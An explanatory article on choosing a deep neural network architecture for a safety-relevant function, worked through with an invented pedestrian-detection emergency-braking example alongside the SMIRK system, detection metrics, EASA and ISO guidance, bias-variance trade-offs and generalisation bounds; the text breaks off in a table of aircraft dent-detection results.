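# Choosing a deep network architecture for a safety-relevant function

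## What is chosen when an architecture is chosen

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically, example after example, until the outputs come close to the labels people have given the data. The architecture is the structure that exists before training starts: the layers, their connections and their size. Engineers who need a network to find pedestrians or outline a tumour usually choose from the many published architectures instead of inventing one. If a wrong output could hurt someone, they must be able to justify their choice.

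### Architecture, training recipe and trained model

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the full design and safety argument of SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Its detector uses the YOLOv5s architecture, a small member of the YOLO family with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights. The training recipe is everything else that shaped those weights. Borg and colleagues trained the detector for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of eight images, without pre-trained weights, and kept the default loss, the formula that scores how wrong an output is. Training produced a file of about 14 megabytes, the trained model, which runs in the simulated car.

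Training the same architecture again from different random starting weights would produce a different model. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that architecture, loss and data together determine the function a network computes, and that two networks can perform equally well yet fail in quite different places, which is called underspecification. An engineer therefore always compares candidates, each consisting of an architecture and its training recipe, rather than architectures alone.

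The training recipe can introduce a hazard that a diagram of the layers would not show. Many recipes include augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) warn in *RF-DETR* against one common alteration, turning images upside down, when training person detectors for self-driving vehicles, because the detector may then mistake reflections in puddles for people.

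Even the trained model may change before it reaches the product. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers to evaluate both the trained model and the inference model, the version converted for the onboard hardware.

### The families of vision networks

Most vision networks start with a backbone, which turns pixels into features. These are grids of numbers that respond to edges and textures and, in deeper layers, to larger shapes. A head then turns the features into an answer, which for a detector is a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1.

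A convolutional backbone slides small filters over the image and applies the same weights at every position. Each layer takes in only a small neighbourhood, so wider context builds up gradually with depth. A transformer cuts the image into patches and applies attention, in which every patch draws information from every other patch in proportion to a learned measure of relevance. Wider context is available from the first layer, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches. Halving the side of a patch gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many comparisons. Designers often limit attention to windows of neighbouring patches to reduce the number of comparisons.

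Heads differ in how they find objects. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, one part of the network proposes regions that might contain something, and a second part classifies each region and corrects its box. A one-stage detector such as YOLO divides the image into a grid, predicts boxes and confidences for every cell in a single pass, and then deletes overlapping duplicates. DETR, a transformer detector, uses neither preset reference boxes nor duplicate removal. *Integrating Affordances and Attention models for Short-Term Object Interaction Anticipation* (2026) describes how a fixed number of learned "object queries" in DETR gather information from the image features, with each query yielding at most one object.

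These labels overlap. "Transformer" describes how a network mixes information and "two-stage" describes how it searches, so a transformer backbone can feed a two-stage head. A network's label can also change after training. Robinson and colleagues trained their network, RF-DETR, while randomly varying its patch size, image resolution and number of decoder layers (the layers that process the queries). An engineer can then select any of thousands of configurations without retraining, and removing the whole decoder leaves a one-stage detector.

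The old rule of thumb that two-stage detectors are more accurate and one-stage detectors are faster is fair as history but outdated as advice. Robinson and colleagues describe a series of newer detectors that improved both speed and accuracy. The survey *Few-Shot Learning in Video and 3D Object Detection* (2025) still repeats the rule, and suggests two-stage designs for medical imaging and one-stage designs for self-driving vehicles that need the speed.

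Any of these designs can start from a pre-trained backbone, whose weights come from earlier training on other, usually much larger, data. The engineer then continues training on the data for the task. Robinson and colleagues replaced the backbone of an earlier detector with DINOv2, which was pre-trained on internet-scale image data, and found a significant gain in accuracy on small datasets. The new backbone was slower, so they had to make other parts of the network faster. The gain is attractive for a team with little labelled video, but the safety function then depends partly on images the team has never seen.

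### Safety-relevant functions and the systems around them

A function is safety-relevant when its wrong output can contribute to harm. A close equivalent in EU law is the term "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, applies the term to a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency is excluded unless its failure would endanger someone. Cars have their own approval rules, but the test is sensible for any product, and a detector that triggers the brakes meets both criteria.

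The words "can contribute" are needed because a wrong output does not always lead to an accident. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, follow the causal model of ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any part breaking. In this model, something in the scene exposes a weakness in the network, and the network gives a wrong output, which may then lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In one of their examples, a network encounters a road sign that requires drivers to stop but was absent from its training data. The car may drive on if the network overlooks the sign, but if the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the car stops and the error does no harm.

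In SMIRK, when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. These checks can reject a false detection, but they cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed, who must then be detected in the next video frame or noticed by the driver.

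The surrounding system can also fail when the detector is right. Once the second network rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as unfamiliar in every later frame, so one mistaken rejection of a real pedestrian can cancel a series of correct detections.

Neither a missed pedestrian nor "ghost braking", an emergency stop for no pedestrian, is a safe error. Borg and colleagues rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but noted that the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking slightly lower in severity, but the driver can do nothing to counteract it.

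### The running example

Suppose that a carmaker's team has to build a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. A camera behind the windscreen feeds the detector, and braking logic uses the boxes and confidences to decide whether to stop the car. The team has a fixed set of driving video in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian, and it cannot record more before the choice is due. The team and its candidates are invented for illustration:

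- Candidate A is a large transformer detector on a pre-trained backbone.
- Candidate B is a two-stage convolutional detector, which examines each proposed region a second time.
- Candidate C is a compact one-stage detector, small enough to leave the car's computer time for other work.

SMIRK is a closely related published example, but its problem is much easier because its simulated world has clear daylight, empty country roads and at most one pedestrian at a time.

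### Counting errors

Counting errors requires a rule for when a reported box matches a real person. The usual rule is that the area shared by the reported box and the box drawn around the person must be at least half of the total area they cover. This ratio is called intersection over union. A reported box with no match is a false positive, and a person with no match is a miss.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real pedestrian. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. All three depend on the confidence threshold below which the system ignores a box. The invented figures below describe one trained model on 1,000 images that contain 200 pedestrians.

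| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes reported | 190 | 230 |
| Boxes that match a pedestrian | 170 | 184 |
| False positives | 20 | 46 |
| Precision | 89% | 80% |
| Recall | 85% | 92% |
| Miss rate | 15% | 8% |
| False positives per image | 0.02 | 0.046 |

Lowering the threshold nearly halves the misses and more than doubles the false alarms, without any change to the network. When two candidates are compared at arbitrary thresholds, the difference in their results may therefore come only from the thresholds.

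Average precision avoids the need to choose a confidence threshold by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Suppose an image contains three pedestrians and the detector reports four boxes, which in order of decreasing confidence are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92. The mean of average precision over several object classes is called mAP.

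Research on pedestrian detection often uses a different summary, the log-average miss rate. As *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) sets it out, one reads off the miss rates m₁ to m₉ at nine points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image, and takes their geometric mean:

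MR = exp[(1/9) Σ ln mᵢ]

*Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working point for a real system. At ten images a second, that is one false positive every second. Borg and colleagues allowed SMIRK only 0.001 per image, which is outside the range covered by the standard summary metric, log-average miss rate. Leading on that metric therefore doesn't show how well a candidate would perform at the false positive rate a brake like SMIRK needs.

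Counting conventions also differ. Under the 2015 paper's rule, a box that overlaps a pedestrian too loosely counts as a false positive, and the pedestrian counts as missed. Borg and colleagues recorded only the false positive. They noted that braking would have been correct in such a case if the person had been on a collision course.

A detector is well calibrated if its confidences match how often its detections are correct. Of 100 boxes with a confidence near 0.8, about 80 should contain a pedestrian. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident, and braking logic that relies on those confidences will brake when no pedestrian is there more often than its designers planned.

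### Dividing the data

A count of errors on images the network has already learned from means little, so developers divide their data into three sets. The European Commission's *Article 3* page of the AI Act uses the same division in its definitions. Developers use the training set to fit the weights of candidates A, B and C. They use the validation set to tune and compare the candidates, for instance to pick C's confidence threshold or to rank C against B. The locked test set gives an independent estimate at the end. In the running example, a colleague outside the team keeps the test video until the team has made its choice.

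SMIRK followed this pattern. The team used about 80 percent of the development images for training and the rest for validation, where it set the detector's threshold at 0.448. It kept all frames from the same video sequence on one side of the split, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Engineers who had not taken part in the development then tested the model on images the developers had never used.

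All of this depends on the road resembling the recordings. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. For example, video recorded in summer contains no winter coats. Abrecht and colleagues also mention the arrival of electric scooters, whose riders are missing from many older datasets.

### Where the search usually starts

Nobody can train every published detector, so a public leaderboard is a reasonable way to make a first selection. A design that does badly at detecting everyday objects is unlikely to excel at detecting pedestrians. Borg and colleagues, for example, chose YOLOv5s by comparing the speed and accuracy figures that its developer had published for several versions, picking the one with the best balance and checking that it worked in their own set-up.

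The best-known table ranks detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. Its main score, mAP, is averaged over the classes and over matching rules that require an overlap of 0.5 up to 0.95. A given gain on giraffes therefore raises the score as much as the same gain on people. The leading detectors from different families have similar scores. *Don't let the information slip away* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 55.2 mAP for YOLOv12 and 53.4 for the transformer RT-DETRv2, while Robinson and colleagues report more than 60 for the largest RF-DETR. Robinson and colleagues also argue that recent detectors are too closely fitted to COCO, and that YOLOv8 in particular performs poorly on datasets with other numbers of images, classes and objects. They are promoting a rival design, so a team should test the claim on its own video before acting on it.

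Pedestrian-only leaderboards are closer to the task, but their scores depend on which pedestrians are counted. The usual setting on the Caltech benchmark, about ten hours of urban driving video, includes only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 percent visible, according to *Hybrid Channel Based Pedestrian Detection* (2019), so the headline figure excludes a child half hidden by a parked car. The detector in *Too Far to See?* (2017) had a log-average miss rate of 1.88 percent for near pedestrians on Caltech and 41.85 percent for distant ones. Detectors have improved a good deal since then, but size still matters enough that Robinson and colleagues report separate scores for small, medium and large objects.

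### The order of the task

SMIRK's developers worked through AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. It has six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The architecture belongs to the fourth, which is later than a search that begins with a leaderboard would suggest. For the team with candidates A, B and C, the work runs as follows:

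1. Trace the hazard to measurable requirements on the detector, and drop any architecture that cannot meet them.
2. Establish which conditions the available video covers, and how small a difference between candidates it could reveal.
3. Train the candidates on the same data with comparable effort, and compare them on the validation set.
4. Measure what the accuracy score leaves out, including which pedestrians each candidate misses, its calibration, its behaviour under distribution shift and its speed on the car's own computer.
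5. Choose a candidate, then open the locked test set once to estimate how well the chosen model performs.
6. Record the choice, the evidence for it and the reasons for rejecting the others.

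## From the hazard to requirements and a shortlist

The hazard in the running example is a collision with a pedestrian whom the detector reported too late or not at all. Before scoring any candidate, the team has to set the longest acceptable delay in reporting a pedestrian and how often the detector may exceed it or miss a pedestrian entirely. Engineers who set these limits after seeing the results are likely to choose ones that their favourite candidate meets.

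### Stopping distance and the time budget

A car at speed v covers a distance vt during the delay t before its brakes act, and a further v²/(2a) while it slows at a constant rate a. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road), the total is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 6.9 + 12.1 = 19.0 m

Each further 100 ms of delay adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance. A car that would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian would hit them at 17 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

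A late detection still has some value. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 15 m, the car hits them at 29 km/h, and at 10 m it hits them at 43 km/h. Below about 7 m the brakes have no time to act. In simulator tests of SMIRK, Borg and colleagues found that the car braked at the first possible image in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian but still hit the person in two of them, where the person had started only 15 m and 20 m ahead. No detector could have prevented these two collisions, so the team should not count such cases against a candidate.

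On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 26 m. The team rounds this up and requires a confirmed detection by 30 m. A miss further away is harmless as long as the detector finds the person in a later image.

The range also determines the smallest pedestrian, in pixels, that the network must detect. In SMIRK's simulated camera, a person's height in pixels is about 896 times their real height divided by their distance. A child 1.2 m tall is therefore 36 pixels high at 30 m and 13 pixels high at 80 m. SMIRK missed about 0.6% of children within 80 m and 24% beyond 80 m. Real streets are far more cluttered than SMIRK's empty roads, so the team might require at least 25 pixels. An architecture that halves the image's width and height to save time would fail this requirement, because the child at 30 m would be only 18 pixels high.

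The half-second of delay has to cover everything between light reaching the camera and the brakes gripping. One possible division, again with invented figures, is 50 ms to capture and transfer the image, 100 ms for the detector, 100 ms to wait for a second image that confirms the first, 200 ms for the brakes to build up pressure, and 50 ms in reserve. A network that needs 180 ms per image exceeds its share by 80 ms, during which the car travels another 1.1 m. The limit has to hold for the slowest image (the worst-case execution time), because one slow image can delay braking for a pedestrian even when the average is within the limit.

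### Limits on misses and false braking

Suppose, for illustration, that the safety engineers accept a collision without any braking in at most one dangerous encounter in 500, and estimate that drivers overlook the pedestrian in one encounter in ten. The detector may then fail in at most 0.002/0.1, or 2%, of encounters. This assumes that the driver and the detector fail independently, but darkness makes both more likely to fail. If drivers overlook three pedestrians in ten at night, the limit for night driving falls to about 0.7%, so a single limit for all conditions would be too lenient at night, when the risk is greatest.

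The 2% refers to encounters, whereas most test scores count images. The difference matters because misses tend to come in runs, and a person the detector misses once is likely to be missed again. If misses were random, a detector that missed 2% of images would miss two in succession only once in 2,500 attempts. In SMIRK's final tests, the detector missed 0.14% of the pedestrians within 80 m. Random misses at that rate would put two or more into the same five consecutive images about 0.002% of the time. The counts that Borg and colleagues report give 0.13%, roughly 70 times as much.

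The team therefore counts an encounter as a miss if the detector has not confirmed the pedestrian by 30 m. If a pedestrian steps out closer than that, the team allows 200 ms from the moment they come into view, the time budgeted for detection and confirmation.

False braking needs a separate limit. Suppose the carmaker tolerates one false emergency stop per 100,000 km. At an average of 40 km/h, that is 2,500 hours of driving, or 90 million images at ten a second. Most false boxes never lead to a stop, because the braking logic ignores boxes outside the car's path and boxes that appear in only one image. If one false box in 100,000 passes these checks, the detector may produce 100,000 false boxes in 90 million images, or about 0.001 per image. If one in 1,000 passes, the limit is a hundred times stricter. The team cannot set the detector's limit without testing the braking logic. The tests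 should include stationary objects, such as a poster of a person, because these produce false boxes in many consecutive images.

A candidate must meet the limits on misses and false alarms at the same confidence threshold. Almost any detector could meet the limit on misses with a low threshold, or the limit on false alarms with a high one.

### SMIRK's requirements and its choice of detector

Borg and colleagues began with a single requirement for the whole system, that it brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They translated the "if" into a requirement to identify every pedestrian whom the radar places less than four seconds from collision, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject objects that do not resemble the training data. They then set numerical limits, most of them for pedestrians within 80 m. That distance fits the four-second rule, because a car at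 SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers 78 m in four seconds.

The table compares four of the limits with the results of the independent final test, first for the detector alone and then with the second network that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
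| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK easily met two further limits. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 cm, with 50 cm allowed, and the slowest image took 52 ms to process, with 100 ms allowed by the requirement of ten images a second. Borg and colleagues judged that a faster reaction would hardly shorten the total braking distance. That is fair for a pedestrian in view from 78 m away, but the 1.9 m saved by reacting 100 ms sooner at 70 km/h matters when a pedestrian steps out late.

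SMIRK's developers used the hazards to decide what to measure, but not to set the required values. They took the 93% detection rate from a worked example in AMLAS, the York method, and checked that their system could reach it. Earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false positives. A 7% miss rate is generous for a hazard that the developers themselves rated as very severe, and it allowed them to accept a poor trade-off. Within 80 m, the second network removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses, nine for every false positive removed. Roughly half of the original false positives were children whose boxes fitted too loosely, and braking for them would have been correct. Nearly all the new misses concerned one simulated figure, a male construction worker, whom the system missed 54 times without the second network and 2,600 times with it. If misses had been limited to 2% of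 images within 50 m, this combination would have failed and the developers would have had to adjust the second network.

Two of the limits also show why exact definitions matter. For the 93% requirement, Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. For the five-image sequences, the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of cases, but the results tables apply a limit of 3%. One of these limits is probably a mistake. The measured rate was 2.3%, so the conclusion that SMIRK met all its requirements holds only if 3% is the intended limit.

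The developers did not mention any of these limits in their stated reasons for choosing the detector. They relied on published speed and accuracy figures, and compared versions of YOLOv5 but no other model family. A wider search would probably have changed little in such an easy simulated world, but the same reasoning would be a weak justification for a car on real streets.

Their criterion for choosing among trained models was more closely tied to the hazard. By default, YOLOv5 gives a 10% weight to average precision at an overlap of 0.5 and a 90% weight to its mean over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Borg and colleagues used only the 0.5 figure, because a simpler measure is easier to interpret in a safety argument. It also suits braking, which depends more on detecting a person than on drawing a tight box around them.

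### Rules and standards on the choice

Some of the most specific wording on choosing an architecture comes from aviation. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. Under its objective LM-01, the applicant describes the architecture, including any smaller models inside it, in the planning documents. Under LM-02, the applicant captures the requirements for the learning process, which include:

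- the model family and how the applicant selects the model
- the explainability of the selected model, meaning how far people can understand why it gives an output
- the loss function and its link to the performance metrics
- measures of robustness and stability, with acceptable levels
- the performance expected on the training, validation and test data.

Robustness is the ability to keep working under difficult conditions, and stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant because they depend on the use, but it expects the disturbances in a stability test to be typical of the operational design domain. For the pedestrian detector, a stability requirement could be that the box around a pedestrian does not disappear when the car drives into the shadow of a bridge. EASA favours no family of networks,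 but an applicant who follows LM-02 has to record the reasons for the choice at the planning stage.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) puts the steps in the same order, with clause 9 on deriving safety requirements and clause 10 on selecting AI technologies and "architectural and development measures". Clause 10 gives examples of such measures for AI systems, a term broad enough to cover both the detector's own layers and additions like SMIRK's second network. The specification addresses machine learning in general and does not cover deep neural networks in detail, so it is unlikely to settle the choice between a transformer and a convolutional design.

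Both texts are guidance rather than law. A carmaker must comply with vehicle approval law, but ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it compulsory. ISO has already marked it for revision. EASA describes its paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, but it may apply the material in individual certification projects. An aircraft developer could therefore have to satisfy LM-01 and LM-02 in practice to gain approval, even before they become general rules.

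The EU's AI Act is binding, and EASA is preparing aviation rules in response to it. The first step is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025 and has not yet adopted. EASA based this rulemaking on the 2024 guidance, so LM-01 and LM-02 are a reasonable preview of what may become compulsory. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and carry the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's list of its recent work for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 included NPA 2025-07 but no second proposal (EASA, 2026). The list also included a third issue of the guidance, proposed in June 2026 with a ten-week comment period, which would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning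 with explicit rules).

The industry's own process standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, are drafting it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. Slides from around that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026, with the supporting information and use cases due in mid-2027. A team that follows any of these texts now should record which edition it used.

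### Drawing up the shortlist

Once the team has written down the requirements, it can separate limits from preferences. Limits come from the hazard, and the team rejects any candidate that breaks one, whatever its other merits. It then uses preferences, such as low power consumption or software the engineers already know, to choose among the remaining candidates.

A single weighted score blurs this distinction. Suppose a larger version of candidate A earns 95 points out of 100 for accuracy and 40 for speed, while candidate C earns 82 and 90. If accuracy counts for 80% and speed for 20%, the larger A wins 84 to 83.6. Its accuracy has offset a delay of 180 ms per image, which the team had ruled out.

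Some limits can remove an architecture before anyone trains it:

| Criterion | Illustrative limit | When the team can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per image on the car's computer | 100 ms for the slowest image | Largely before training |
| Height of a 1.2 m child at 30 m, as the network receives it | at least 25 pixels | Before training |
| Missed encounters | at most 2%, and 0.7% at night | After training |
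| False positives per image | at most 0.001 | After training |

Running time depends mainly on the architecture, the image size and the hardware, and much less on the values of the weights. Engineers can therefore time an untrained network on the car's computer, and also check whether it fits into memory and whether the hardware supports all its operations. This takes far less effort than training and helps the team avoid becoming attached to a design it cannot use. The team should repeat the timing on the trained model, since the number of boxes it outputs can affect how long later processing takes.

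The shortlist should include at least one simple candidate as a baseline. Candidate C, trained with its published default recipe, can serve this purpose. If A and B are no better than C at avoiding harmful errors, the team has no safety reason to accept their extra size.

The shortlist should also contain an option without a neural network, even if the team expects to reject it, because the comparison helps the team see which part of the function needs a network that recognises people. EASA observes that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods, in which people write the rules. For pedestrian detection, this could be an older detector that looks for outlines its designers specified by hand. If the car also carries a radar, a simpler option is to brake for every object on a collision course. In SMIRK's tests, that rule would have braked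 in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and all 13 with a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid. Those 13 would count as failures under SMIRK's requirements, because its designers left other obstacles to other systems, but on a real road it may be right to brake for a solid object in the car's path.

The team then records why it admitted each candidate and what would eliminate it. Candidate A is on the list because its pre-trained backbone may make up for limited video, and B because examining each region a second time may reduce false braking. C provides the baseline and leaves the most computer time free. The team also keeps a record of the larger version of A, rejected at 180 ms, so that it can reconsider that version if the carmaker fits a faster computer.

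The limits belong in the same record, with a date and the names of those who agreed on them. Keeping them in one file that the test software reads directly would prevent a mismatch like SMIRK's 1% and 3%. If the team has to change a limit later, for instance because the brakes respond more slowly than expected, it should note the reason and apply the new limit to every candidate, including those it has already rejected.

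## What the available data can support

Candidates A, B and C all fit on the car's computer, but the team's fixed set of video may not contain enough examples to train each of them well. The number of images can overstate how varied the examples are, because a pedestrian who stays in view for four seconds at ten images a second supplies 40 images of the same person in the same coat on the same street. The team should count distinct pedestrians and journeys as well as images.

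### Bias and variance

Imagine training one candidate many times, each time on a fresh set of recordings from the same roads. Bias is the error that remains when the outputs of all these models are averaged. Variance measures how widely the individual outputs scatter around that average. For a numerical output, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the two add up exactly:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

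Noise is the error that no model could avoid, for instance because the measured distances are themselves inaccurate.

Suppose a small network's estimates have a bias of 2 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Leaving out noise, its expected squared error is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 m². A larger network has a bias of only 0.5 m but a standard deviation of 2.5 m, which gives 0.25 + 6.25 = 6.5 m², so the small network is better. With four times as much data, variance typically falls to about a quarter while bias stays much the same. The expected squared error would then be about 4.06 m² for the small network and 1.81 m² for the larger one, so the larger network would be better.

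Under objective LM-07-SL (SL stands for supervised learning, or training on labelled examples), EASA asks applicants to account for this trade-off when they choose a model family. Applicants also have to show that their training process is reproducible. In most cases EASA expects them to pick the model with the lowest validation error, but it allows a simpler model with more bias if that model meets the required metrics, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may perform more consistently on new data. The team could therefore choose C over a higher-scoring A, provided C meets every limit. But if the limit on misses is lenient, a simple model could meet it and still overlook many people whom a better model would find.

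EASA suggests estimating variance with methods such as k-fold sampling. The team could divide its journeys into five groups and train each candidate five times, leaving out a different group each time and measuring the errors on it. Large differences between the five results suggest that the candidate depends heavily on which journeys it was trained on.

EASA's later objective LM-08 is less helpful. It defines bias as the mean error on the training data and variance as the statistical variance of that error. A large network that has memorised its training images makes almost no errors on them, so both figures would be close to zero however badly it performed on new roads. The validation results that EASA specifies under LM-07-SL are more useful.

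### Very large networks

As a network grows, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can only just fit every training label, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this double descent. The classical account predicts only the first fall, as bias decreases, and the rise, as increasing variance outweighs the drop in bias.

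A common explanation is that a network with barely enough freedom to fit all the labels can do so in very few ways, and must distort its outputs to fit mislabelled or unusual examples. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and the usual training methods tend to find smoother ones. The equation for bias and variance still holds, but variance no longer rises steadily with network size.

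The team therefore cannot reject A just because it has more weights than there are training images. COCO has about 118,000 training images, far fewer than the 7.5 million weights of even the small YOLOv5s. The team also cannot assume that a larger network will be better. The height and position of the peak depend on the amount of data, the number of wrong labels and the training recipe, and stopping training early can remove it. Double descent also concerns average error, which can fall while the error on a rare group, such as wheelchair users at night, stays high.

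### A generalisation bound, worked through

A mathematical guarantee would be more convincing than a rule about size. Under objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants for generalisation bounds, which limit how far the error in use can exceed the error on the training data. Such a bound holds with a stated probability, and only if the training examples are independent and come from the same conditions as the inputs the network will receive in use.

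The classic bound goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. It measures the complexity of a model family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane, for example, can separate three suitably placed points into two classes in all eight ways, but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. In the form EASA quotes, with n training examples, VC dimension d and a probability δ that the bound fails:

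gap < √{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}

For a VC dimension of one million, ten million examples and an error probability of 0.001, this gives:

gap < √{[1,000,000 × ln 20 + ln 1,000] / 10,000,000} = √0.2996 ≈ 0.55

A model that made no errors in training could still be wrong on 55% of new examples without violating the bound. Accepting a higher error probability would hardly help, because ln 1,000 contributes only 7 to a sum of about three million. Reducing the gap to 0.02 would take about 27 billion independent examples. Recording that many at ten images a second would take 86 years of continuous video, even if every image counted as independent.

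The formula also cannot rank deep architectures usefully. For a given amount of data, it depends only on the VC dimension, not on what the network has learned. The smallest network would therefore rank first before training, and would still rank first if it missed half the pedestrians afterwards.

More recent bounds take account of the trained weights, but they have not solved the problem for large networks. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports a two-year project for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The consortium calculated four bounds for each of three aviation functions:

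| Function | Trainable weights | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in aircraft skin from photographs | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | about 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

The consortium assumed in its calculations that the loss could not exceed 10 for the dent detector or 1 for the other two functions. Even the lowest bounds for dents and speech exceed these maximums, so they rule out no possible loss.

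ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case. Its networks are small and have only a few numerical inputs, and an existing table supplies the correct output for a huge number of input combinations. Even so, a small error can lead to the wrong command. The network estimates a score for each possible manoeuvre and selects the one with the lowest score, so a small error can reverse the order of two scores that differ by only 1%.

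EASA acknowledged in 2024 that bounds for large neural networks are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It suggested either compressing the network to reduce its complexity or using bounds that do not depend on complexity. Applicants calculate these latter bounds during testing, which requires a large test set in addition to the training data. EASA also left open the possibility of sharper bounds in future. For choosing between A, B and C, measured errors are more informative than any of these bounds.

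### Inductive bias and pre-training

Training data never fully determine what a network should do with a new image. The architecture and the training recipe supply the remaining assumptions, which researchers call inductive bias. This is different from the bias in the equation above, although a badly chosen assumption can increase that bias.

A convolutional network has two useful assumptions built in: neighbouring pixels are related, and a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. A filter that learns the outline of a leg on the left of the image also responds to one on the right. Sharing filters across the image greatly reduces the number of weights. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, whatever the size of the image. Fully connecting two 100 × 100 grids with 64 channels each would take about 410 billion.

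Like a convolutional network, a transformer applies the same weights to every image patch, but basic attention treats distant and adjacent patches alike. The network has to learn from examples which patches belong together, so transformers trained from scratch have tended to need more data. The original Vision Transformer, published by Google researchers in 2020, scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images. It overtook them only after pre-training on far larger collections. Later training recipes with stronger augmentation narrowed the gap, and designs that limit attention to nearby patches restore part of the convolutional assumption that nearby pixels are related.

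Pre-training on other images supplies much of this knowledge, so the team needs its own video only to adapt the backbone's features and train the head. Engineers can also freeze some layers, which leaves fewer weights to fit and usually reduces variance, but the frozen features may not suit the new task.

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum et al., 2023) compared many publicly available pre-trained backbones, along with randomly initialised ones, on natural, medical and satellite images and on detection and other tasks. Convolutional networks pre-trained with supervision on large datasets still did best on most tasks, despite the growing popularity of transformers. That ranking is now out of date because both the backbones and their pre-training data have changed. In 2025, Robinson and colleagues' gain on small datasets came from switching to DINOv2, a transformer backbone pre-trained on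 images without labels. Their result is good evidence for that pre-trained backbone, but it does not show that transformers in general need less data. A's advantage from pre-training could disappear if B and C also started from strong pre-trained backbones.

Pre-training does not always make up for a shortage of examples. For the aircraft inspection function, the MLEAP Consortium started from a YOLOv5 model pre-trained on everyday images and trained only some of its layers. Average precision was 62% for dents and 41% for lightning strikes, against a target of 95%. Dents in reflective metal have little in common with the objects in everyday photographs.

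The consortium then tried three sizes of YOLOv8, a newer design. The results below are for 1,044 images containing 316 dents, with a required overlap of 0.5:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, small | 69.4% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| YOLOv8, small | 86.3% | 84.9% | 89.2% |
| YOLOv8, medium | 85.9% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| YOLOv8, large | 88.5% | 79.7% | 86.6% |

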